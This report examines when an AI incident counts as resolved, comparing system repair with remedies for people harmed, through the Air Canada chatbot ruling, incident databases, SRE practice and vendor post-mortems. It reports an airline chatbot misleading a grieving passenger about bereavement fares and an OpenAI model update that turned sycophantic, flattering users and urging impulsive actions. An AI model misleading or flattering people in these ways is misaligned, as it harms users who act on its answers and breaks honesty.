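# When Is an AI Incident Resolved? Fixing the System and Restoring the People Harmed

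## What is an AI incident, and what could closing one mean?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system leads to harm. The company that runs the system, a regulator or the editors of a public database must eventually decide that the incident is over. They may mean that engineers have stopped or repaired the system, or that someone has found the people it harmed, told them what happened and put things right as far as possible. These can happen months or years apart. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims decision about an air fare, a promise to correct the system and an order to pay the customer came a year apart.

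### The Air Canada chatbot

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. According to the chatbot's answer, a passenger who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's policy, on another page of the same site, excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 (all sums are in Canadian dollars), bought a return ticket five days later for $845.38, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

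On 5 February 2023 Moffatt emailed Air Canada a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The airline gave no refund but offered a $200 coupon as a goodwill gesture, which Moffatt did not accept.

Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal without a lawyer. On 14 February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. He found negligent misrepresentation, meaning the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements to customers accurate. He ordered it to pay $812.02 within 14 days: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. Air Canada said that it would comply and that it considered the matter closed, as CTV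 News reported in *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*.

Rivers ordered only the payment of money. The tribunal can also order a party to do or stop doing something, but he made no order about the chatbot, and his decision does not record whether anyone corrected its wording. The refund and any repair to the chatbot could therefore happen independently.

### What counts as an incident

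Much later work builds on a definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that drafts policy standards. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, describe an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

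- injury or damage to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

Financial loss falls under harm to property, so a few hundred dollars of overpaid air fare is enough to count as an incident. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects cases from the news. Its entry on the case, *Air Canada Ordered to Compensate Passenger Misled by Chatbot's Incorrect Fare Advice* (2024), classes it as an incident because the loss had actually happened.

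Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda put these in a separate category of "AI hazards". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach with others. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes both alleged harm and near harm. The AIAAIC Repository, a similar collection, includes events that potentially cause harm. Statutes tend to define narrower categories of serious incident.

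The disagreement affects when an incident can be closed. A near miss usually leaves nobody who needs a remedy, so repairing the system can be enough to close it. A rule that no incident closes until the people harmed have a remedy therefore fits the OECD's definition fairly well, but a database that also records near misses would need an exception for them.

The OECD definition covers when an event becomes an incident but not when the incident ends. A follow-up paper, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), sets out 29 reporting criteria but states that it gives no specific guidance on corrective action afterwards. Sidhu and colleagues list the question of when a single incident begins and ends among the field's open problems, along with whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The answer to the second question affects the first.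 If the Air Canada incident was Moffatt's overpayment, the tribunal's order more or less ended it. If it was a wrong answer that any grieving passenger might have received, paying one of them did little to end it. Rivers had only one claimant before him, and his decision does not mention a search for others.

Harm separates an incident from a hazard, but it does not seem to follow that an incident lasts as long as its harm. A fire brigade ends its call-out when the fire is out, even if the house is a ruin, and this doesn't mislead people because they know what a fire brigade is for. AI incident reports have no such agreed purpose. Sidhu and colleagues found no consensus on whether they should support an analysis of causes, flag cases for investigation or reveal patterns across many cases.

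### Five events, five possible closing dates

At least five events could mark the closing of an incident, and only some of them have firm dates in the Air Canada case.

| Event | What is true from then on | Air Canada case |
|---|---|---|
| Harm begins | Someone has lost something because of the system | 11 November 2022, when Moffatt bought the first ticket |
| Containment | The harm no longer continues or spreads | No date in the decision |
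| Mechanism fix | A change to the model, data, software or procedure has removed the cause | Airline notes the issue on 8 February 2023; no date for the correction |
| Affected persons identified and told | The operator knows whom it harmed, and they know too | Moffatt contacted the airline on 17 November 2022; no sign of a search for others |
| Remedy | The people harmed have received something for it | Ordered on 14 February 2024, due within 14 days |

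A record with only one date in effect treats an incident as over as soon as it has happened, though the start of the harm seems an odd moment to close it. The AI Incident Database's entry on the Air Canada case, *Incident 639*, has an incident date of 11 November 2022 and a "Responded" label, but no end date. Treating an incident this way is defensible for a one-off error.

In computer security, containment means preventing an incident from expanding (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, their guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats removing whatever let the attacker in as a separate, later step. For AI systems, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists measures such as disabling an application, revoking access to a model or rolling back to an earlier version known to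 be safe. An operator can take these measures quickly because none requires understanding what went wrong. Retraining the model, which the same agenda lists, is closer to a fix. Sometimes containment makes a fix unnecessary, as when a company withdraws a product for good.

Switching off a system does not always contain the harm. Moffatt bought the second ticket on 16 November, still relying on the chatbot's answer from the 11th. If Air Canada had taken the chatbot offline on the 12th, Moffatt would probably still have overpaid for that ticket, because the wrong information had already been given. A message to Moffatt could have prevented this. Telling people is therefore partly containment, even though it usually comes later in a list of steps.

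The mechanism fix depends on what one identifies as the cause. In this case the cause could be one misleading passage, which someone could rewrite in minutes. It could also be that nothing checked whether the chatbot's answers agreed with the airline's policy pages, and rewriting the passage would not fix that.

Nelson and colleagues treat notification, the formal informing of affected customers and others, as a separate task. At Air Canada, the customer informed the company instead. This is probably common. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, and they add that some diffuse harms come to light only if those affected speak up. That works when the error is visible, but an applicant rejected by a faulty screening tool sees only the rejection, not the error that caused it.

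The last event, the remedy, is also hard to date, because an operator can offer one, a court can order one, and the person harmed can receive one on different dates. If offering any remedy were enough to close an incident, Air Canada could have closed its incident with a coupon worth less than a third of what Rivers later awarded.

The order of events can also vary, since a company may refund a customer immediately and take months to find the bug. The word "recovery" can mislead. Nelson and colleagues use it to mean restoring assets and operations after an incident, so an organisation can recover fully in their sense while its customers are still out of pocket.

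### What restoration can consist of

Victim restoration means returning the people harmed, as far as possible, to where they would have been without the incident. For what this can involve, the UN General Assembly's *Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation* (2006), which the Assembly adopted in December 2005, offers a useful vocabulary of five forms of reparation:

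- Restitution returns the victim to the situation before the violation, for example by giving back property, a job or liberty. After an AI incident it might mean reinstating a benefit that an automated check had wrongly cancelled.
- Compensation is payment for damage that one can assess in money. The Assembly includes lost earnings, lost opportunities in work and education, physical and mental harm, and the cost of legal help.
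- Rehabilitation is medical and psychological care, along with legal and social services.
- Satisfaction is a mixed group: establishing and publishing the facts, a public apology, a court decision that restores someone's reputation, sanctions against those responsible. Stopping a violation that is still going on belongs here as well.
- Guarantees of non-repetition are reforms that make a recurrence less likely. The Assembly had in mind things like civilian control of the armed forces and independent courts.

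A mechanism fix matches only the last of these, and containment falls under satisfaction. An operator could therefore do both perfectly and still provide no restitution, compensation or rehabilitation.

The Principles concern gross violations of human rights law and serious violations of the laws of war, and their preamble states that they create no new legal obligations. An overcharged airline passenger is not a victim in that sense, and nothing in the text binds a chatbot's operator. This report uses the Principles as a list of things that repair might include. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites the same text and sorts responses to AI incidents into acknowledgment, attribution, remedy and reform. It classes Air Canada's promise to update its chatbot as acknowledgment, the earliest and least demanding of the four. Its definition of "remedy" is broader than usual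 because it includes fines, which generally go to public authorities and not to the people harmed.

Rivers used a slightly different standard from the UN's restitution. He held that Moffatt should be "put in the position they would have been in" without the misrepresentation, whereas restitution restores the situation before the wrong. The rejected job applicant, for example, had no job before the error but might have had one without it. In such cases the tribunal's standard is more demanding, and the remedy is harder to calculate because it requires a guess about what would have happened.

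Calculating the award took some judgement, even with one passenger and two tickets. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, so without the chatbot's error Moffatt might not have travelled at all. Rivers instead awarded roughly what Moffatt would have received if the chatbot's answer had been correct, which was the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare. The award also seems slightly too low. The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision produce a difference of $670.88, but two $10 addition errors reduced it to $650.88.

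### Who is affected by the choice

The closing date determines when an operator's staff can move on to other work and how well the company appears to handle its failures. The company largely controls the repair, but a remedy requires finding the people harmed, agreeing with them on what they lost and sometimes waiting for a court. If the company must keep incidents open until the remedy is complete, some will stay open for years through no particular fault of its own. A regulator needs to know both whether the danger persists and whether the company still owes anyone anything. The European Commission's form for serious incidents has a single, undefined "end date", which could mean the end of the danger or the end of the company's obligations.

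An incident's measured duration depends on which event counts as its end. The Air Canada incident lasted 89 days if counted from the first ticket to the airline's admission, but 460 if counted to the tribunal's order. Sidhu and colleagues mention the idea of asking reporters to mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This is sensible but would not help here, because both dates are exact. Average durations from a dataset that mixed the two conventions would mean very little.

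If the airline had closed the file on 8 February 2023, its records would have shown the incident as finished while Moffatt spent another year sending emails and pursuing a tribunal claim. Moffatt at least had a screenshot, a death certificate and persistence. A passenger who had not saved the answer from the chat would have had a much weaker claim, and one who gave up after the first refusal would have had no order for payment.

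## What do incident databases show about what happens after harm?

The AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are public collections, and probably the first places to look for how AI incidents usually end. All three depend mainly on the press, and they record what went wrong much better than what anyone did about it afterwards. Researchers who searched one collection for signs of a response found that people harmed had received compensation in about 6% of incidents, and that changes to the system were reported in about 11%.

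### How a news story becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a news article or official document to the AI Incident Database through a web form. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) describes how editors handle these submissions. Each one is entered as a "report", which counts as evidence. Editors then write a separate, short record of the event or attach the report to an existing record. They normally add a later lawsuit, recall or apology to the existing record.

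By September 2026, incident numbers on the AI Incident Database's home page had reached 1697. In one recent entry, an AI scribe, software that takes notes during appointments, wrongly mentioned psychedelic mushrooms in an Australian patient's medical record. In another, a police lieutenant in Kansas used a licence-plate reader system to monitor his estranged wife. That entry was added in September 2026 with a local television report of his arrest from October 2022. An editor adding a case this old could look up how it ended, but the guide doesn't require it.

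Volunteers maintain the AIAAIC Repository, also drawing mostly on news coverage. Its entries include a summary, an analysis of causes and implications, and an account of later developments. Xiao and colleagues chose it over the AI Incident Database because they found it broader and more detailed. Such differences in structure and detail make the collections hard to combine, as *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) points out.

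The OECD has automated most of the work. Its monitor draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort the AI-related groups into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title, summary and other details when the entry is created. The monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be listed as a separate event.

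The Air Canada case became news because of the tribunal's ruling, so the monitor's entry has the compensation in its title. If a newspaper had picked up Moffatt's complaint in November 2022, the entry would probably have described only a misled passenger, and the award 15 months later might have been recorded as a second incident.

### Is there a field for the ending?

Atherton and McGregor list no field for a mechanism fix, a remedy or a closed status. The incident date marks when the harmful event happened or the harm began. Four fields record the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed and the systems involved. The description, of around 500 characters, can mention an early response "when that response helps close the event", but editors should usually leave out later developments. They can add those as dated lines in an editor's note, for example to record that someone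 has corrected, compensated or restored something. The note is optional, so an entry without one may mean that nobody acted after the incident or that no editor has checked it since.

The AI Incident Database seems to have once had a field for when an incident ended. Turri and Dzombak's *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists both a beginning and an ending date among its fields, but only a year for AIAAIC. An ending date is hard to fill in, however. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which families faced false accusations of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the financial burdens were severe. Editors cannot easily tell when harm like that ended, or whether each family's experience is a separate incident.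 They are also unsure when it started, because they don't know when the algorithm became part of the decisions.

The OECD lists the title, summary, type and severity of harm, affected stakeholders and country among the details its AI incident monitor records, but no field for what happened after the harm. AIAAIC puts that information in the narrative text of its entries, so anyone who wants to count remedies has to read them.

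### The "response" tag

The closest thing to an outcome field is the "response" tag, which the AI Incident Database's editors have used since early 2023. The database's page *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* gives the tag's original, narrow meaning as a public, official response from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. Such a response would typically explain what happened, why, and what the organisation had done or would do to "remediate" the incident and prevent another.

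In one of the page's examples, a Knightscope security robot ran into a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in July 2016. Knightscope gave its account of the collision, apologised publicly and described how it would put things right with those involved. The editors criticised the company only for giving few details about prevention. In their other example, Facebook removed networks of fake accounts, some with AI-generated profile pictures. Remediation there meant taking the accounts down and did not involve the people the accounts had misled.

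Since October 2026 Atherton and McGregor's guide has had a much wider definition. A response is now any concrete action that someone takes because of the incident, whether that person works for the developer, a court, a regulator or an insurer. They sort responses into six types:

- containment, such as suspending a system or disabling a feature
- correction, such as updating a model or restoring an account
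- investigation, by the company or by an outside body
- accountability, which includes fines, recalls, court orders and settlements
- redress, such as a refund, compensation, medical support, reinstatement or an apology
- governance change, such as new review controls or access restrictions

A rule for closing incidents would need similar distinctions. However, the guide has no field for the type of response, so the "Responded" tag alone doesn't show whether a company switched something off or paid people back. Readers of the Air Canada entry have to open the attached reports to find out. The types also don't fully separate penalties from compensation, because a settlement counts as accountability, alongside fines, even when the money goes to the people harmed.

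### What proposed report forms would add

A company or regulator filling in a report form knows things that journalists don't, so a better form could capture more of what follows an incident. But the existing proposals for such forms concentrate on the harm and the system.

Perset and colleagues narrowed 88 criteria to the OECD's 29. They drew the 88 from the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incident monitor and the AI Incident Database. They kept a criterion if at least three of these four sources already had it, or if it added essential detail that the others missed. A question about remedies would have to qualify as essential detail. It could hardly meet the first condition, because the classification scheme describes systems rather than incidents and the AI Incident Database has no remedy field. Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory.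 Perset and colleagues suggest that particular regions might also want to ask about causes, impacts and mitigations.

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University proposes components for a mandatory incident report, including the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, the circumstances, and "remediability", which concerns whether anyone can put the harm right. Knowing this early is useful, since an overcharged fare is easier to reverse than a wrongful arrest. But remediability is a property of the harm, so a company could correctly report a loss as fully remediable and never repay it. CSET also recommends an independent agency to uncover information not yet available at the time of the report, which may do more for late remedies than an extra field on the initial form.

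A framework for India from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras does include a resolution stage. Any such stage needs a definition that makes clear whether repairing the system is enough to complete it. Without one, it has the same weakness as the undefined "end date" on the European Commission's form.

### What followed 1,060 incidents

Because no field recorded what happened after the harm, Xiao and colleagues looked for it in the text of all 1,060 complete entries that the AIAAIC Repository had received before December 2024. Three researchers read the summaries and noted who had done what. They judged that 671 incidents had led to something more tangible than a statement, such as refunds, redesigns or investigations with consequences. From a random sample of 200 of these, they derived ten types of action and grouped them under four goals.

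They then used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to label the whole set. From each summary and its linked articles, the model extracted pairs of actors and actions and marked which of the ten types were present. In their published sample prompt, the researchers instructed it to count only what the text explicitly states.

Some form of acknowledgment turned up in 54% of incidents and attribution, meaning an investigation or lawsuit, in 47%. Remedy appeared in 15% and reform in 28%. The individual actions are more informative:

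| Action | Goal | Incidents | Share of 1,060 | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by the responsible party | Acknowledgment | 541 | 51.0% | 85% |
| Public outcry | Acknowledgment | 95 | 9.0% | 85% |
| Investigation | Attribution | 357 | 33.7% | 80% |
| Lawsuit or other legal action | Attribution | 176 | 16.6% | 95% |
| Fine, ban, prosecution or dismissal | Remedy | 114 | 10.8% | 95% |
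| Compensation | Remedy | 65 | 6.1% | 80% |
| Design change | Reform | 112 | 10.6% | 80% |
| Content removal or product recall | Reform | 121 | 11.4% | 90% |
| Law or policy change | Reform | 79 | 7.5% | 95% |
| Discontinuation | Reform | 47 | 4.4% | 85% |

The 15% for remedy includes fines and other punishments as well as compensation for victims, which was reported in 65 incidents, or 6.1%. (The paper's discussion gives 7%, which looks like a rounding error.) About 159 incidents had a remedy of either kind, so roughly 60% of those involved a punishment but no reported payment to the people harmed.

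Even the 6.1% counts incidents rather than people, and an incident qualifies if anyone received anything. The 65 incidents include one in which a Milan court ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 over damaging autocomplete suggestions, and another that led to $10.5 million in relief from General Information Services and a subsidiary for people with inaccurate background checks. The count does not show whether the money reached everyone affected or covered what they had lost.

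Some victims in the other 94% of incidents may still have received a remedy, because compensation in this coding means money or something material. A corrected decision or a sincere apology would not qualify, although either might be what the person wanted most. Some entries may also be near misses, with nobody to compensate.

Design changes are the closest category to a mechanism fix. Xiao and colleagues found them in 112 incidents, nearly all made by companies. LinkedIn, for instance, revised an algorithm that predicted names, using more diverse data to reduce gender bias. Reported fixes and compensation are both rare in these entries, and the ratio between them is less than two to one. One might expect reported fixes to be common if companies routinely repaired their systems and forgot about the victims. Even counting removals, recalls and discontinued products, which are mostly containment,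 at most 26% of entries include a reported change to the product.

The 28% for reform is a poor measure of repair. The paper discusses removals and recalls under remedy, but the reform figure reaches 28% only if they are counted as reform. The figure also includes new laws that don't fix any particular system, such as South Korea's ban on possessing sexually exploitative deepfakes (realistic AI-generated fakes of real people).

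To check the coding, the researchers compared the model's answers with human coding of 200 cases, 20 for each action. The model matched the human coding in 87% of cases overall, but in only 80% (16 out of 20) for compensation and the same for design changes. Because compensation is so uncommon, a few false positives would change its figure a lot. If the model wrongly recorded compensation in 3% of the incidents that had none, about 30 of the 65 it recorded would be false. It may also have missed real payments. The difference between 6.1% and 10.6% is therefore uncertain, but the contrast between either figure and the 51% of incidents with a public statement seems reliable.

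The paper also counts each action separately and without dates, so it cannot show how many of the 112 redesigns came with compensation or how long people waited for the money after a repair.

### Who gets a response

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied a March 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database, which contained 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Editors had tagged 163 of the reports as responses, and these belonged to only 48 incidents, or 5%.

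By the researchers' count, only five of the 163 tags fit the narrow definition then in force, which covered official, proactive responses from a developer or deployer. Many of the others were quotes that a company had given to a journalist or regulator, often blaming a supplier or the user. The rest recorded what victims, parents, police and politicians did. The editors had hoped for responses directly from companies, but none seemed to have come that way. Some of the other 158 would presumably qualify under the 2026 definition, so a new count might show more responses even if companies behaved the same way.

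This helps to explain why incidents with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the incidents with responses. Most involved deepfakes. For example, the database lists 21 responses to the circulation of fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school. Parents organised, police investigated and state politicians promised a new law. Having an obvious company to hold responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which the same organisation built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with responses.

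Richards and colleagues also suggest that organisations get fuller responses than individuals. They call the evidence tentative, and it rests largely on two Microsoft incidents. After its chatbot Tay posted racist and antisemitic messages on Twitter, Microsoft published a blog post. When another Microsoft system harmed an organisation, the company opened an official inquiry within a month. The two cases may differ in many ways besides the type of victim, and an inquiry does not in itself restore anybody. The idea is still plausible, because an organisation is more likely to have lawyers and a business relationship that the company wants to keep.

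Outside pressure seems to have helped individuals. Among incidents that drew a response, the researchers found seven in which a company had harmed users of a system it both built and ran. In three, authorities held the company to account, in some cases under existing trading or data law. The other four mostly led to little more than an acknowledgment or a feature being temporarily switched off.

### What the press misses

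Both studies can count only what journalists reported and someone then added to a database. Some of the resulting errors raise the counts and others lower them.

| Gap or distortion | Likely effect on the figures |
|---|---|
| Companies settle privately | Compensation looks rarer than it is |
| Companies repair systems without announcing it | Fixes look rarer than they are |
| A remedy comes after the coverage has stopped | Compensation looks rarer, especially for recent incidents |
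| Some incidents leave nobody to compensate | Low compensation looks more like neglect than it is |
| Reporters treat a promise or an order as if it were done | Fixes and compensation look more common than they are |
| Nobody notices the harm, or nobody reports it | Fixes and compensation both look more common than they are |

Late remedies could change these findings considerably. Xiao and colleagues found legal action in 176 incidents, and few of those cases had been resolved by the time of the study. Some will end in payments not counted among the 65. Someone would have to recheck the old entries to find them.

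Unreported harms are more troubling because rereading existing reports won't reveal them. Atherton and McGregor warn that the database probably over-represents wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language news. They expect it to under-represent harms inside private organisations and harms that occur through routine administration. People who never learn of the error are unlikely to receive a remedy, and their cases are also missing from the total.

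These gaps mean that 6.1% is not an estimate of how often people harmed by AI receive compensation, and the true rate could be higher or lower. However, the real difference between how often systems are fixed and how often people are compensated is probably larger than the AIAAIC data show. A company can change its software without telling anyone, whereas a private settlement requires someone who knows about the harm and pursues a claim, so unreported fixes are probably more common than unreported payments.

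The OECD is developing open submissions for its incident monitor and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the news articles it draws on. These changes would capture more of the remedies that come through courts years later, but not those that companies pay privately.

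## When do software teams call an incident resolved?

Software teams usually call an incident resolved when the service works again for its users, even if nobody yet knows what went wrong. This is the convention in site reliability engineering (SRE), a practice for keeping large online services running that Google developed in the 2000s and many other companies have adopted. The *Incident Response* chapter of Google's SRE guidance defines resolving an incident as "mitigating the impact and/or restoring the service to its previous condition". The definition doesn't mention the cause of the fault or what users lost while it lasted.

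It is reasonable to call an outage resolved when service returns, since people who couldn't open their email mostly stop losing anything once they can. But an AI system can also give wrong answers while running normally, and improving its later answers doesn't help the people who already acted on the wrong ones.

### From the first alert to the action items

An incident starts when a program that monitors something like the error rate detects a problem, or when a person complains. One engineer takes charge as incident commander, while others work on the fault or keep customers informed. Google took this structure from the Incident Command System, which firefighters set up in 1968 to manage wildfires.

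Engineers at Google first assess the impact, then mitigate it, then look for the root cause. Google reasons that customers want the errors to stop and don't care whether anyone understands what caused them. Mitigation is close to containment, and might mean rolling back a recent release or steering traffic away from a failing data centre. The engineers fix the cause and write the post-mortem, an analysis of what happened and what to change, only after the incident is over.

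One of Google's own cases shows the risk. On 22 May 2017 an engineer noticed that new software for Google Home, a voice-controlled speaker, was fetching voice-recognition files every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. The team blamed a known bug, asked for a higher limit on requests and resumed the release. On 31 May customers reported that their speakers answered every command with an error message. Another increase in the limit seemed to help, and by the next day users reported that the trouble was over. The release reached everyone on Saturday 3 June, and that weekend half of users' requests failed. On Sunday afternoon a manager raised the limit again and the errors stopped. Google counts the incident as over at that point, although the team identified the root cause only shortly afterwards. In its review, Google counted three successful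 mitigations and concluded that the team should have held the release back after the first.

AI companies' public status pages follow the same convention. OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in ChatGPT Codex* (2025) is a log of a brief fault in its coding assistant. Staff applied a mitigation at 10:15 p.m. and marked the incident resolved 15 minutes later because the affected services had recovered. The log does not include a cause. Recovery can also be short-lived. On 23 July 2026, ChatGPT and other services recovered from a network failure at 11:16 a.m., but an infrastructure provider's automatic defences against floods of traffic then caused a second disruption that lasted until 2:26 p.m. (OpenAI, 2026). In another outage, OpenAI restored service by rolling back a faulty configuration, but customers were disrupted again after a separate bug in the deployment system went undetected.

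Google's chapter includes a more careful closing procedure, described by PagerDuty, a company that sells software for alerting engineers. After an incident of more than ten hours in October 2017, PagerDuty's incident commander checked with the engineers for each service that the service had recovered, and assigned the post-mortem, before closing the incident. These steps guard against a false recovery and a forgotten post-mortem, but they concern only the service.

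### Closing the incident but not the problem

IT service management, the wider discipline of running computer systems for staff and customers, has separate terms for what an SRE team works on before and after closing an incident. ITIL, its best-known body of guidance, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, and a problem as the cause, or potential cause, of one or more incidents. The support desk can close an incident as soon as a workaround lets people use the service again, but the problem stays open until someone has dealt with the cause. By these definitions, Google Home had something like three incidents and one problem.

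A company that keeps both records has one date for when the disruption ended and another for when its cause was fixed. An AI incident register modeled only on the incident record would not track the fix. Including both records would still leave out the people harmed, such as a passenger whom a chatbot misled about a fare, because the records cover only interrupted services and their causes.

Cybersecurity teams have a stronger reason to find the cause before they close an incident, because an attacker who got in once can return the same way. In the NIST guidance, Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes before a restored system returns to production. They also want system owners to confirm that operations are normal, and staff to keep monitoring the restored systems. The organisation then declares the end of recovery "based on criteria" and completes a report on the incident,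 the response and the lessons learned.

Nelson and colleagues don't list the criteria for deciding when recovery ends. The draft of NIST's *Guide for Cybersecurity Event Recovery*, a companion document, has a section on setting them during planning, so each organisation presumably writes its own. A hospital or a bank could therefore decide that recovery ends only when it has told everyone affected, but the guidance doesn't require it to. Nelson and colleagues recommend notifying affected third parties in accordance with regulations, laws and contracts, so whether outsiders are told depends largely on those rules.

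### Post-mortems without blame

SRE teams try to write post-mortems without blaming individuals. *Incident Management*, an online handbook, compares this with a restaurant manager who, after a waiter's accident, asks whether the tray was overloaded or the floor was wet. The manager can dry the floor, which also protects the next waiter. Blame also discourages candor, because an engineer who expects punishment is tempted to leave out the mistyped command that would have explained the incident.

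*Google SRE Book*, a set of reading notes on Google's earlier handbook, recommends writing a post-mortem for every significant incident. The notes treat incidents that triggered no alert as especially valuable because they probably reveal a gap in monitoring. This advice suits AI systems, whose wrong answers often trigger no alert.

People harmed by an incident may want to see someone punished. A blameless analysis doesn't offer that, but it can still help them by establishing the facts. The company can also accept responsibility or pay them without blaming an employee.

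The useful output of a post-mortem is its list of action items, the changes that should prevent a recurrence or limit its effects. In its guide to incident management, Google recommends agreeing on targets for completing them. The items then join the team's backlog, where teams weigh them against work on new features. Under this procedure, an incident can be closed before any of its action items are completed. One Google outage, in which customers in Europe could not create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes, produced 28 action items. Google's chapter doesn't report how many of them its staff completed. Companies seldom publish such figures, so outsiders have little basis for estimating how often action items go undone.

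### How incidents end in Microsoft's AI services

The best evidence on how AI services recover in practice comes from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. Its general dataset contained hundreds of thousands of incidents in services such as Azure OpenAI, which gives businesses access to GPT models. The study excluded incidents that were still active. For comparison, it also included an equal number of incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services.

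They used a smaller set of high-severity incidents with detailed root cause analyses to study symptoms, causes and mitigations. Two researchers labelled these incidents by hand and agreed closely, scoring 0.89 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Because of company policy, they withheld the exact number of incidents and reported times without specifying the units.

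| Measure | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors reported | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (normalised units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents mitigated by improvised, ad hoc steps | 22.4% | 54.7% |

Generative AI incidents took about 72% longer to mitigate on average. (A later passage of the paper gives a ratio of 1.83, which doesn't match.) The researchers attribute the delay partly to immature monitoring and partly to hard-to-diagnose causes. For example, a worn-out graphics chip can make a model produce gibberish.

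Most incidents ended without engineers rewriting code. Besides those ended by ad hoc steps, 19.7% went away by themselves and 15.2% ended with a rollback. Code bugs caused 21.5% of incidents but code changes ended only 7.6%, so at least 64% of the incidents caused by code bugs ended some other way. Engineers may well have fixed many of those bugs later. The study measures time to mitigation, and it pools "Mitigated" and "Resolved" incidents, although Microsoft's records distinguish them.

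In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents, the service ran but its output was invalid. Most of these involved poor answers, and the rest involved content filters that let harmful material through or blocked legitimate requests. These cases most resemble the incidents in public AI databases, and Chen and colleagues note that users are often the ones who report them. The paper doesn't cover what happened to the bad answers already delivered, or whether any customer got money back.

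The paper also found that low-severity incidents took much longer to mitigate than the others, because engineers let them wait. Microsoft typically rates an incident as high severity when it disrupts many customers, so a fault that seriously harmed one person could plausibly be rated low severity and left to wait.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did about their own faults

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff saw by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version, which took about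 24 hours.

OpenAI tentatively attributed the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The rollback didn't depend on this explanation being right. OpenAI reported that traffic was running on the old version but gave no measurement of sycophancy before and after the rollback. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time, and the tests it did have had looked good before the launch. OpenAI promised to add a sycophancy test and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases.

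OpenAI gave users two public explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the earlier and shorter one, reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Finding those who had been harmed would therefore have been difficult, and the longer explanation describes no attempt to do so. It also offers nothing to people who had acted on bad advice during those few days.

Anthropic had a messier case later that year, when three overlapping bugs degraded some of its Claude models' answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, a misconfiguration that corrupted output, and a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for the chips. The routing error affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, on 31 August.

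Anthropic's status log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives several dates that could count as the end of the incident. On 9 September staff declared two issues resolved, one of which had begun on 5 August. On 12 September they found that the second issue had also affected another model, Opus 3, and announced that they had identified the root causes and deployed mitigations for each. They closed the incident on 17 September, after five more days of monitoring, and published a post-mortem. Anthropic may have been right on 9 September that the bug was resolved, but it did not yet know all the models the bug had affected, so it could not have told everyone who needed to know.

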